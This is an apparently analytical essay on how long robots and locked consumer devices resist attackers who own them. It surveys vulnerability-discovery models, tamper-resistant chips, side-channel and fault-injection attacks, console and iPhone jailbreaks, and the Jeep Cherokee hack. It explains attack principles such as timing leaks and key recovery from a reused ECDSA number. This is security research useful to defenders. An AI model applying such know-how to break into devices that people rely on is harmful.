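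The K/t formula did badly in a later test. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012) fitted six formulas to the vulnerabilities reported in 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. If the rate of discovery falls as K/t, the running total should grow with the logarithm of time. The data ruled this out for 16 releases and were inconclusive for the other, Internet Explorer 7. An S-shaped curve proposed by Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya did best, and the data ruled it out for only three releases. The curve has three phases: people first learn how the software works, then find flaws at a steady rate, and finally lose interest as users move on.

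This counts against using K/t to forecast a product's vulnerabilities from its release date. It counts less against Anderson's reasoning, because his t is hours of testing, whereas Nguyen and Massacci had only months since release. If people search harder as a product becomes popular, the total number of vulnerabilities found can rise in a straight line even though each hour of work finds fewer. Their data can't be used to separate the increase in searching from the decline in what each hour finds. They concluded that the formula does not suit vulnerabilities, because outsiders have stronger and longer-lasting reasons to look for them than testers have to look for ordinary faults.

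None of the six formulas fitted Firefox 1.0. Reports of flaws rose steadily for about 20 months, levelled off for another 20, and then rose again. Nguyen and Massacci think people were by then finding flaws in later versions that still contained much of the old code. A retired robot could be exposed in the same way if its maker reused its software in newer models.

### Keeping the design secret

A robot maker might keep the robot's design secret to lengthen the search. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies not to rely on secret designs, writing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Software is a less clear case, because publishing the source code helps both people who want to fix flaws and people who want to exploit them.

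Anderson proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. Suppose flaws take λ times as long to find without the source code.

1. After t hours without the code, testers have done only as much as they could have done in t/λ hours with it. They have removed fewer flaws, so someone with the code would now find flaws at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t.
2. An attacker who also lacks the code works λ times more slowly, and so finds flaws at a rate of λK/t ÷ λ, or K/t.

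This is the same rate as for an open design. The result requires many independent flaws, testers who find them at random, a maker who fixes them at once, and equal access for attackers and testers. If the maker's staff test with the source code and attackers work without it, the attackers' rate is only K/(λt), and secrecy helps. Anderson cites one estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. He expected the advantage to disappear once tens of thousands of outside customers were testing a product without the code. Humanoids have far fewer customers, so their makers might keep the advantage longer.

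Anderson lists many other ways in which real systems depart from the ideal. Some favour secrecy, at least for a time. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly check open code for it, but has to experiment on a closed product. Others make secrecy dangerous. For about 20 years, few outsiders examined the obscure processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, so the lack of published attacks didn't show that the processors were secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Because the flaws were related, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.

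Makers can also waste the time that secrecy gives them. Anderson's team once kept a flaw private for nine months so that the vendor could fix it, but the vendor's departments spent the whole time arguing over whose fault it was.

Secrecy may also change who searches for flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) models this as a game between "good" hackers, who report flaws, and "bad" hackers, who exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, and more skilled hackers are more likely to be the first to find its flaw. Only closed systems have a cost to examine, and bad hackers are more willing to bear it because they tend to gain more from a flaw.

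Suppose a flaw is worth $20,000 to a criminal and $5,000 to an honest researcher, and examining a closed robot costs $8,000. The researcher would lose $3,000 even if he were certain to find the flaw first, so he examines an open robot instead. A criminal with no rivals would gain $12,000 from the closed one. Anyone who finds the closed robot's flaw will therefore be a criminal. Actual rewards for reporting flaws in robots can be even less attractive. One researcher earned $6,700 for three months' work on a humanoid.

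Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one, and good hackers are less likely to be. They estimate that, if a fifth of the hackers are bad, 82 hackers are enough in 48 of the 54 settings they tried. The number needed rose to 4,303 when the closed system was expensive to examine, skill mattered a lot, and good and bad hackers had nearly the same motives.

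The proof doesn't cover every closed system. The simplest version, with two hackers, requires that a flaw be worth at least twice as much to a bad hacker as it costs to examine the system. If the cost is higher, perhaps nobody will examine the closed system, and secrecy may work. The general proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. Anyone can read published source code for free, but testing it on a humanoid means getting hold of one. Park and Park acknowledge that a small cost for everyone could undo their result when the number of hackers is very large, though they expect the result to hold in practice.

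### When repairs take time

The K/t model assumes that the maker fixes each flaw immediately, and Park and Park leave out what happens after a discovery. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the delay before repair. New flaws appear at a steady rate. The maker takes some time to discover each flaw, which then waits in a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers who know about the flaw attract others, and each attacker exploits it once and leaves.

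Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. The rates below are per unit of time.

| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New attackers drawn in by each active attacker | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Net growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Maker's rate of discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
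| Repair capacity | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| New vulnerabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spare repair capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per vulnerability | 34 | unbounded |

The expected number of exploits is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the maker's rate of discovery and its spare repair capacity. After the doubling, repairs are fast enough but discovery is too slow. The chance that the maker has still not discovered a vulnerability after time t falls as e^(−0.5t), while the number of attackers grows as e^(0.55t). The rare vulnerabilities that stay undiscovered for a very long time therefore attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits is infinite, although each vulnerability is exploited only a finite number of times.

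Cosandal and colleagues doubled how fast attackers recruit others but not how fast they finish and leave, so the net growth in attackers rose almost fourfold. Their result therefore doesn't show that AI favours attackers whenever both sides improve equally. If every rate in the table doubled, including the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear, events would happen twice as fast and the expected number of exploits would still be 34. In reality, the number of attackers also can't grow for ever. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the expected number stays finite.

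How the maker divides its effort also matters. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and repair capacity, the best plan is to set the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. In the doubled case, this would mean raising the discovery rate from 0.50 to 0.85 and cutting repair capacity from 2.00 to 1.65. By their formula, the expected number of exploits would then be about four, compared with the original 34.

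## Laboratory attacks on chips built to resist tampering

Since the 1990s, researchers have published attacks on the protected chips that hold devices' secret keys, often reporting the time and equipment each attack needed. These figures are relevant to the fourth claim, that an attacker will succeed at a price worth paying. They matter most for an owner who can take his robot apart in private.

### Smartcards and security processors in 1996

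Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, surveyed attacks on smartcards and other security chips and added some of their own. They used IBM's classification of attackers:

- Class I, clever outsiders, may be very intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. They usually exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialist training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system.
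- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, and may recruit insiders.

The classes describe skill and money, so a robot's owner could belong to any of them. Anderson and Kuhn considered the critical question to be whether an attacker could be alone with the device. Banks kept their PIN-checking computers in small safes that erased the keys when someone opened the lid. A service engineer could have disabled the lid switches on one visit and taken the keys on the next, but the banks accepted this risk because they watched the room. A pay-TV customer can attack a card at home unobserved.

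Attacks on such cards were cheap. Anderson and Kuhn used $30 worth of pharmacy supplies to expose a smartcard's chip and keep it working. A Cambridge laboratory had worked out the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks. Some pay-TV pirates used focused ion beams, which can cut and rejoin the wires inside a chip. These machines cost several million dollars, but people with small budgets could rent time on them.

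Kuhn's own target was the Dallas DS5002FP, from a series that a European signals agency had described as the most secure processors on general sale. It stored its program in encrypted form in a separate memory chip and decrypted it only inside the processor. One version had a metal layer that destroyed the key if anyone probed through it, but Kuhn's attack required no probing. The processor encrypted its memory one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so he could substitute guesses for the encrypted instructions and watch how the processor reacted. He learned enough to make it output its memory. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory, with a PC and about $300 of other equipment, which made him a class I attacker.

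After reading a draft, a senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The cost has since risen for some chips. One firm spent half a million dollars trying and failing to work out how a games console recognised its maker's own memory cards.

### Probing, side channels and fault injection

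A probing attacker opens the chip's package and reads signals from the wires inside, using fine needles or a beam. To defend against this, designers cover the chip with a wire mesh that sets off an alarm when cut, and encrypt data even as it moves within the chip.

A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use or radiation. Suppose a lock compares a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Each correct digit makes the check take slightly longer, so an attacker who times it can find the digits one by one, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Power measurements can let an attacker work out a cipher key in pieces in the same way. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, so an attacker who can test each byte separately against the measurements has only 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities to consider instead of 2^128.

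Programmers can prevent timing leaks by making a calculation take the same time whatever the secret is. They can also mix fresh random numbers into each calculation so that the chip's power use no longer follows the key. This makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the leak entirely. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers can still succeed by combining several measurements or by training a neural network on a copy of the chip whose key they know.

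Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use. A brief voltage drop or a laser pulse at the right moment might make the chip skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. Chips can carry sensors for light, voltage and temperature, and programmers can repeat important checks so that one mistake isn't enough. But sensors also react to harmless events. Anderson and Kuhn describe a smartcard chip with a detector for abnormally slow clocks, because attackers slowed the clock to step through a program. Ordinary fluctuations at power-up caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the detector. A robot's motors draw current in sudden bursts, so its designers may also have to deal with false alarms.

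### Seals and erasable keys

Tamper-evident devices show that someone has opened them, for example through a broken seal. Tamper-responding devices erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion. In an early IBM design, four layers of wire thinner than a hair surrounded the processor, its memory and a battery, all embedded in hard epoxy. Damage to the wire could trigger erasure.

Hospital staff could see from a broken seal that a visitor had opened their robot overnight, but a seal does nothing against an owner who breaks it himself. Erasing the keys works against an owner, as long as the device always has power. Cutting power to the memory isn't enough, because some memory chips keep their contents for seconds without power, and for minutes or hours if an attacker freezes them. A fall or a repair could also set off a false alarm, which would leave the robot unable to prove its identity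 or read its files until the maker restored the keys.

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a funded organisation left alone with them, and both were sensors for verifying arms treaties. One type sat inside a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, and inspectors visited it without warning.

### How evaluators put a price on an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate security products. For smartcards and similar chips, evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and number of samples it requires. They add points if the attacker needs special test samples from the maker. They score the attack twice, once for finding and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another device from written instructions, and add the two scores.

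ENISA's guidance works through an invented example in which an attacker uses a laser to make a poorly protected chip skip an authentication check:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
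| Equipment | €10,000 to €200,000: 3 | €10,000 to €200,000: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The total of 18 falls in the Basic band, which runs from 16 to 20. If the maker glues the chip to another chip that it needs to function, the attacker will probably destroy several samples while separating them, and the score rises to 24.

The top band, High, starts at 31. By ENISA's tables, an attack would score 31 if an expert with equipment worth over €200,000 and no inside knowledge took two months to find it and three weeks to repeat it. A top rating therefore means that the evaluators found no attack scoring below 31, though one may exist. Their time is also limited. According to the guidance, testing a new chip should take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one.

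The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) covers whole devices in protective cases, the closest match to a robot. It adds as many as nine points to an attack's difficulty score for the risk that someone notices the attacker, and all nine if the attack needs a week or more of access. A robot's owner doesn't run that risk, so an attack that scores 25 with all nine points, at the bottom of the Moderate band, scores 16 for the owner, at the bottom of the band below.

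Evaluators can also miss cheap attacks. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed how to use simple tools to tap two models of card terminal found in British shops. Both models had passed evaluations, but an attacker could compromise a terminal in under a minute.

### Getting keys out of a module without opening it

The IBM 4758 was a security module that banks used to protect the keys for their cash machines. It had a sensing mesh and erased its keys if it detected drilling or extreme temperatures. In 1998 it became the first product certified at level 4, the highest in the US government's standard for such modules.

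In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two Cambridge researchers, showed that one bank employee could extract the module's keys without touching the mesh. The weakness was in IBM's banking software, which ran on the module and accepted commands from other programs to create, combine and export keys. An employee with permission to combine key parts could use a series of permitted commands to obtain a large batch of keys for the old DES cipher, and then had to find only one of them. With 65,536 keys in the batch, for example, the expected search shrinks from about 2^56 guesses to about 2^40. The employee could then use that key to export the others.

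The attack required about 20 minutes of access to the module, a $995 circuit board and two days of searching. IBM first said that a real bank's safeguards would prevent the attack, then released corrected software in early 2002. The level 4 certificate had covered the hardware and its basic start-up code, but not the banking software.

A robot with a well-protected key chip could have the same weakness. Its main computer must be able to use the chip to decrypt files or sign messages, so an intruder with root access to that computer can do the same without learning the key.

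### EUCLEAK

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on security chips made by Infineon. He demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in. For each signature, the chip picked a secret random number and did a calculation that took slightly more or less time depending on the number. Roche opened a YubiKey, recorded its electromagnetic radiation for a few minutes while it signed, and calculated its private key, which would let him make a copy of the device.

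The equipment cost about $11,000, according to SC Media. The maker, Yubico, replied that an attacker would also need physical possession of the device and might need its owner's password or PIN. Gizmodo's *It's Possible to Clone YubiKeys Thanks to a Newly Discovered Vulnerability* points out that the attacker would have to reassemble the YubiKey and return it to avoid suspicion. NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they protect against fake login pages, a far more common danger. Infineon corrected its software, but YubiKeys already sold with the old version can't receive the update.

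Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria. After NinjaLab described it, a team at the security company NCC Group repeated the attack in two weeks with equipment it built itself, according to Kondziela (2025) in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

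### Encrypted memory in servers

Some server processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts. Enclaves are supposed to protect a customer's data even from people with access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. Three attacks published in 2025 broke this protection with small circuit boards placed between the processor and its memory.

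WireTap records the encrypted data as it passes. The processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can gradually build a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into the originals. The attack costs about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). The researchers extracted a key that Intel's enclaves use for remote attestation, a signed report that lets another computer check what software a device is running. With that key, they could forge reports that looked genuine.

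Battering RAM actively interferes with the memory. Its board behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses so that the attacker can corrupt data or restore an old copy, as The Hacker News (2025) describes. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the board for less than €50. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, extends WireTap's method to newer DDR5 memory, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges. The attack's inventors also spent less than $1,000.

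Keysight traces WireTap and Battering RAM to memory encryption that doesn't check whether anyone has altered the data or replaced it with an older version. Kuhn had exploited a similar gap in the Dallas processor almost 30 years earlier. Intel's first enclaves included such checks but could protect only a small amount of memory. Intel left the checks out of its later server processors so that enclaves could be much larger.

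Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside the threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to stop. Their technical documents support this, but a cloud company's own staff can reach the memory sockets, so customers who want protection from those staff still depend on the data centre's locks and cameras.

### A robot that its owner can open

A robot's owner has no locks or cameras to get past, so he will probably extract its keys eventually if he pays for the equipment or expert help. He could then run altered software on the robot while it reported to the maker's servers that its software was unchanged. The cost of the server attacks is not a direct guide to the cost of this one, because the memory in small onboard computers is usually soldered down, which makes it harder to intercept than modules that plug into a socket.

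The damage to other people depends on whether the robots share a key. If they do, the attacker has broken into the whole fleet rather than just the machine he already owned. When finding an attack exposes a master key shared by every device, ENISA gives no points for repeating the attack. If the laser attack in the example exposed such a key, its score would fall from 18 to 8, which is too low for any rating. The outer key that Mayoral-Vilches recovered from the G1 was shared in this way. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn already advised engineers to design systems so that an attacker who breaks a moderate number of devices can't cause a disaster.

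Physical attacks spread slowly when robots don't share a secret. An attacker who needed a day alone with each robot would take 27 years to alter 10,000 of them, and would first have to get hold of them. In slides on scoring attacks, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, treats remote attacks on connected devices as of much greater interest than physical ones and calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic".

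But a physical attack can be the first step towards a remote one. An attacker who reads the firmware out of his own robot can search it for flaws to exploit remotely in other robots of the same model. The GlobalPlatform slides note that current scoring methods do not really account for attacks made up of several parts.

Published attacks also give a biased picture of how well chips resist tampering. Researchers who fail to break a chip after six months seldom write a paper about it, so the literature shows what successful attacks required but contains little evidence of how often attackers give up.

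## How long locked consumer devices stayed locked

Consumer devices fill part of this gap, because every model has a launch date and counts as unbroken until someone publishes a way in. Makers have sold millions of locked consoles, phones and disc players, and some buyers wanted to run their own software, copy games or switch phone networks. These buyers had as much private time with their devices as a robot's owner has with the robot. The time from launch to break is therefore a rough test of the third claim, that a persistent attacker will find and exploit a flaw.

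### From launch to first break

*Console Hacking 2010*, a conference talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) from the console-hacking group fail0verflow, listed 13 locked devices. Hackers had opened 11 of them within 12 months, and the median time was three months. The iPad lasted one day, while the PlayStation 3 lasted four years. The talk gave no time for the PlayStation 2.

The table below adds DVD encryption and some later devices. A break here means someone published a way past a main protection, even if it didn't give full control.

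| Device | Launch | First public break | Years between | Cause | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Nov 1996 | Oct 1999 | 2.9 | Weak cipher, and a key left exposed in a software player | No |
| First Xbox | Nov 2001 | Mar 2002 | 0.3 | Secret start-up code travelled unencrypted between chips | No |
| PlayStation 3, hypervisor | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 | 3.2 | Electrical disturbance of the memory, set up from Linux | Sony blocked it by removing Linux |
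| PlayStation 3, signing keys | Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | 4.1 | A "random" number that never changed | Partly |
| First iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | 0.03 | Software flaws | Yes |
| iPhone 4S to X, start-up code | Oct 2011 | Sept 2019 | 8.0 | Flaw in handling USB connections | No |
| iPhone XS to 11, start-up code | Sept 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | Flaw in the USB controller's set-up | No |
| Nintendo Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | 1.1 | Start-up code did not check the length of incoming data | No |
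| Xbox One, app system | Nov 2013 | July 2024 | 10.6 | Flaw in the operating system's core | Yes |
| Xbox One, start-up code | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | 12.3 | Fault injection | No |

In the table, the time for the iPhone's start-up code starts at the release of the oldest affected phone. The iPhone X, which was also affected, had been on sale for less than two years when the flaw became public in 2019.

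How long a device stayed locked also depends on what counts as breaking it. Chen (2019), a Microsoft security engineer, claimed in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both lasted almost six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* dates the PlayStation 4's jailbreak to 2016, but a jailbreak gives the owner root access and does not always let them run copied games.

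The first two devices in the table failed because of where their makers put a secret. Every DVD player needed a key to decrypt discs, and in 1999 programmers found one that a software player had left exposed. Film companies could stop supporting that key on new discs, but the cipher was so weak that within weeks an analyst showed how a home PC could recover a disc's key in seconds without any player's key. Microsoft hid the first Xbox's start-up code inside a chip and put a decoy in a separate memory chip. The real code still had to travel to the processor, and a graduate student read it on the way with a simple custom circuit board. The secret key he found was the same in every console of that version.

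### The PlayStation 3's signing error

The PlayStation 3 checked a digital signature on each program before running it. Sony made the signatures with ECDSA, a standard method that uses elliptic curves. Bushing and colleagues explain the calculation with five numbers:

- e, which anyone can calculate from the program;
- k, Sony's private key;
- m, a secret random number that the signer must choose afresh for every signature;
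- R, which the signer calculates from m;
- S, the result.

S = (e + kR) ÷ m

A signature consists of R and S and gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, the key k and a number m. A second signature adds another equation but normally also a new m, so the attacker still cannot solve for k.

Sony used the same m every time. R then stayed the same too, and two signatures were enough:

m = (e₁ − e₂) ÷ (S₁ − S₂)

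k = (m × S₁ − e₁) ÷ R

This example uses small numbers, but real signatures use enormous ones and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. Suppose the private key k is 7, m is 3 and R is 5. A program with e = 10 gets the signature S = (10 + 7 × 5) ÷ 3 = 15, and one with e = 4 gets S = (4 + 7 × 5) ÷ 3 = 13. An attacker who knows only e, R and S can calculate m = (10 − 4) ÷ (15 − 13) = 3, and then k = (3 × 15 − 10) ÷ 5 = 7. With k, he can sign any program and the console will accept it as Sony's.

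The flaw was in Sony's program, not in ECDSA itself, which requires a new random number for each signature. Sony's program reused the same one. EUCLEAK, the attack on YubiKeys, also worked by learning about this number, but it needed measurements of the chip's electromagnetic radiation. On the PlayStation 3, ordinary algebra was enough to calculate the signing key once the group had extracted decryption keys through a separate bug.

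Sony had not put its private signing key in the console, but the signatures it sent out with its software revealed it. A robot maker that keeps its private signing key on its own premises could lose it in the same way. Sony could switch to new keys in an update, but according to bushing and colleagues, two of the programs that ran during start-up could not be updated on any console already sold.

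Sony's updates had already failed to stop an earlier hack. In August 2010 sellers began offering PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners run copied games. Sony fixed the flaw the device exploited, but hackers then used a leaked service program to reinstall older, vulnerable software on their consoles.

### Start-up code that no update can reach

In secure boot, each stage of the start-up process checks the next stage's digital signature before running it. Nothing checks the first stage, so it has to be trustworthy. It is part of the root of trust, the small piece of hardware and code that every later check relies on. Makers usually burn this first code into the processor, as a boot ROM, so that an intruder can't replace it. But the maker can't replace it either, so any flaw in it remains for the life of the device.

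Apple has had this problem twice in recent years. The checkm8 flaw, published in 2019, affected the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, though from the iPhone 5S onwards a separate security processor still helped to protect files locked with the owner's passcode. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which affects the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 among other devices. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that an attacker needs physical access and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

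The usbliter8 attack was possible because the phone's USB controller, which handles data arriving through the cable, could write to parts of memory it should not have touched. Apple's earlier chips avoided this by resetting a memory address after each packet of data, and chips from the A14 onwards are set up correctly. TechSpot also notes that an extra memory protection made the iPhone 11 harder to attack than the XS but did not prevent the attack.

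Nintendo's Switch stayed locked for only 13 months. Its Nvidia processor had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without properly checking the length, so an attacker could send too much and overwrite memory that controlled what the processor did next. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles, and by 2020 people were selling add-on chips that used fault injection to unlock those too. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, cites the Switch to argue that protection against someone who holds the device always fails eventually.

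### The Xbox One after 12 years

The Xbox One is the best evidence that such protection can at least last a long time. Its boot ROM was the one critical program that Microsoft couldn't change. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, the console's other layers were protected separately, and their keys changed as the software evolved. Someone who broke one version therefore couldn't decrypt or run future updates.

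In July 2024, two developers published a flaw that gave control of the part of the system that runs apps on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of them didn't consider it a jailbreak, because Microsoft's developer mode already gave users control of that part. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack used (Xbox One Research, 2024).

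In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Microsoft had heavily reviewed the boot ROM's code, which was only about 19 kilobytes, added random delays to make faults harder to time, and disabled the connections that engineers use to watch a chip at work. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes an account of how Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to follow what the processor was doing.

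He then used two brief voltage disturbances. The first made the processor skip the step that switches on its memory protection, and the second made it run data he supplied. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took millions of runs. If each restart took one second, 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours, and two million runs would take 23 days.

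The attack succeeds before the console has checked any signatures, so an attacker can decrypt and alter all the software that loads afterwards. Microsoft can't fix this with an update, but each owner has to open the console and solder parts to its main board. Kotaku reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model. The later One S and One X remained unbroken at this level. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against such disturbances as a feature of the One X. That may be why the One X hasn't been broken this way, or researchers may not have adapted the attack yet.

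### How far the record can be trusted

The devices in the table are famous largely because somebody broke them. Suppose ten models launch together, five are broken after an average of two years, and five are still unbroken after ten years. An average taken from a list of breaks would be two years, because it would leave out the five models that lasted longest. A fair count must include the One S, the One X and iPhones with the A14 chip or later, for as long as their start-up code remains unbroken. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor object that researchers often cite console modification chips as evidence but rarely discuss the makers' mistakes or the overall security design. A cheap attack on a badly designed console is weak evidence that a well-designed robot could be broken as cheaply.

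How long a device has been on sale is also a poor measure of attacker time. *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, 2026) reports that one person defeated the console's security chip after four years of work. Few people had any reason to attack the chip, because pirates had long since found other ways to run copied PlayStation 2 games. In icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, a researcher recalls finding nothing useful when he first examined the console's hypervisor, the software that keeps other programs separate, nearly 15 years earlier. He later broke it, testing his ideas on a console he had already modified by other means.

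Fail0verflow made the best-known argument about incentives. At launch, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, and the group claimed that this kept skilled hackers content. According to The Escapist, its members said they would have gone on tinkering with Linux if Sony had left it alone, and considered the console's security so bad that four years was an inconceivably long time. The order of events gives this some support:

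1. In September 2009 Sony released the PlayStation 3 Slim, which did not support Linux.
2. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz got past the hypervisor on an older console.
3. In April 2010 Sony removed Linux from the older consoles with an update.
4. In August 2010 PSJailbreak went on sale.
5. In December 2010 fail0verflow presented the signing error.

One of the presenters also wrote on Slashdot (2010) that people had known practically nothing about the PlayStation 3 about ten months earlier. If so, most of the serious work happened in 2010, and the three quiet years before it are weak evidence that the design was strong.

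But Hotz succeeded before Sony removed Linux from his console, and he used Linux to do it. Sony gave security concerns as its reason for the removal, so the hacking was partly a cause of the decision as well as a result. The sellers of PSJailbreak were after money. Fail0verflow explained its motives only after it had succeeded, when it had a grievance against Sony. In its slides, the group dated the break to 12 months after Sony "closed" the console, but didn't name the event it was counting from. Twelve months fits the interval from the Slim to PSJailbreak, but the group gave its talk about nine months after the April update. Losing Linux probably brought in some skilled people, though nobody can tell how much of the four-year delay it explains.

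Kotaku reports a similar argument about the Xbox One, that owners had less reason to break in because a developer mode had let them install their own apps and emulators (programs that run games from older consoles) since 2016. This doesn't explain why the console stayed locked for its first two years, before the mode existed, or why people who wanted to copy games failed for another ten. The PlayStation 4 launched in the same month and was broken into much sooner, but it was also a more attractive target because it sold twice as well. The law affects incentives too. Hawking (2026) explains in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* that US copyright rules allow people to jailbreak phones but not consoles.

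Even so, incentives probably don't explain all of the difference between devices. Microsoft's first console stayed locked for four months, its second for 12 months and its third for more than 12 years. Gaasedelen's attack is more direct evidence that design mattered, because he needed special tools and millions of attempts to get past protections that the first Xbox didn't have. Devices have stayed locked for anything from days to more than a decade, with design making a large difference, and the record doesn't show a fixed time by which every device is broken.

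The delays may also be getting shorter. An attack released in autumn 2026 works on PlayStation 5 software that was then about two months old, whereas earlier jailbreaks usually worked only on much older versions. Hawking wonders whether AI coding assistants helped, but he offers no evidence and had not spoken to the hackers.

### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, used laptops at home to take control of a Jeep Cherokee that a journalist was driving on a motorway kilometres away. They turned on the wipers, changed the radio and air conditioning, and then cut the transmission so that the car slowed down among lorries. In a car park, they also disabled the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel, but only at low speed in reverse.

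The researchers got in through the car's entertainment system, which had its own mobile-phone connection and accepted commands without a password. The system's main computer could not send commands directly to the brakes or steering, but a second chip connected it to the car's internal network. The researchers replaced that chip's firmware with their own version, which the chip accepted without checking for a signature.

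The work took about a year, and the pair had already spent time attacking other cars. They estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable to the same attack. Even if both had worked full time, they would have spent about 4,000 hours, or roughly half a minute per vehicle. Someone who had to open each car and solder parts to it, as with the Xbox One, could not have reached so many.

Three days after the journalist's article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. It sent owners USB sticks with corrected software, which they could install themselves or have a dealer install. The mobile network also blocked the connection that the attack used, which protected cars whether or not anyone had installed the update.

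## What vulnerability records show about ordinary software

Most of the code in a humanoid robot comes from outside robotics, including the Linux operating system, web servers, and libraries for video and encryption. Public records of flaws in such software go back decades and cover far more cases than the history of locked consoles. These records are relevant to the second and third claims, that every complex system contains a vulnerability and that a persistent attacker will find it.

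### How long a flaw stays hidden

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of 207 exploits that a private group had shared with them. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The vulnerabilities stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

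With an average life of 6.9 years, a single flaw has a 48% chance of staying secret for five years if flaws become public at a constant rate. An attacker who holds three independent flaws has an 86% chance that at least one stays secret that long.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection each year. They calculated this separately from the 6.9-year average, and the two figures fit poorly, since a steady 5.7% a year would imply a much longer life. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software to estimate that 15% to 20% are rediscovered each year. Many people search those programs at once, whereas sellers of exploits prefer flaws that they expect others to miss.

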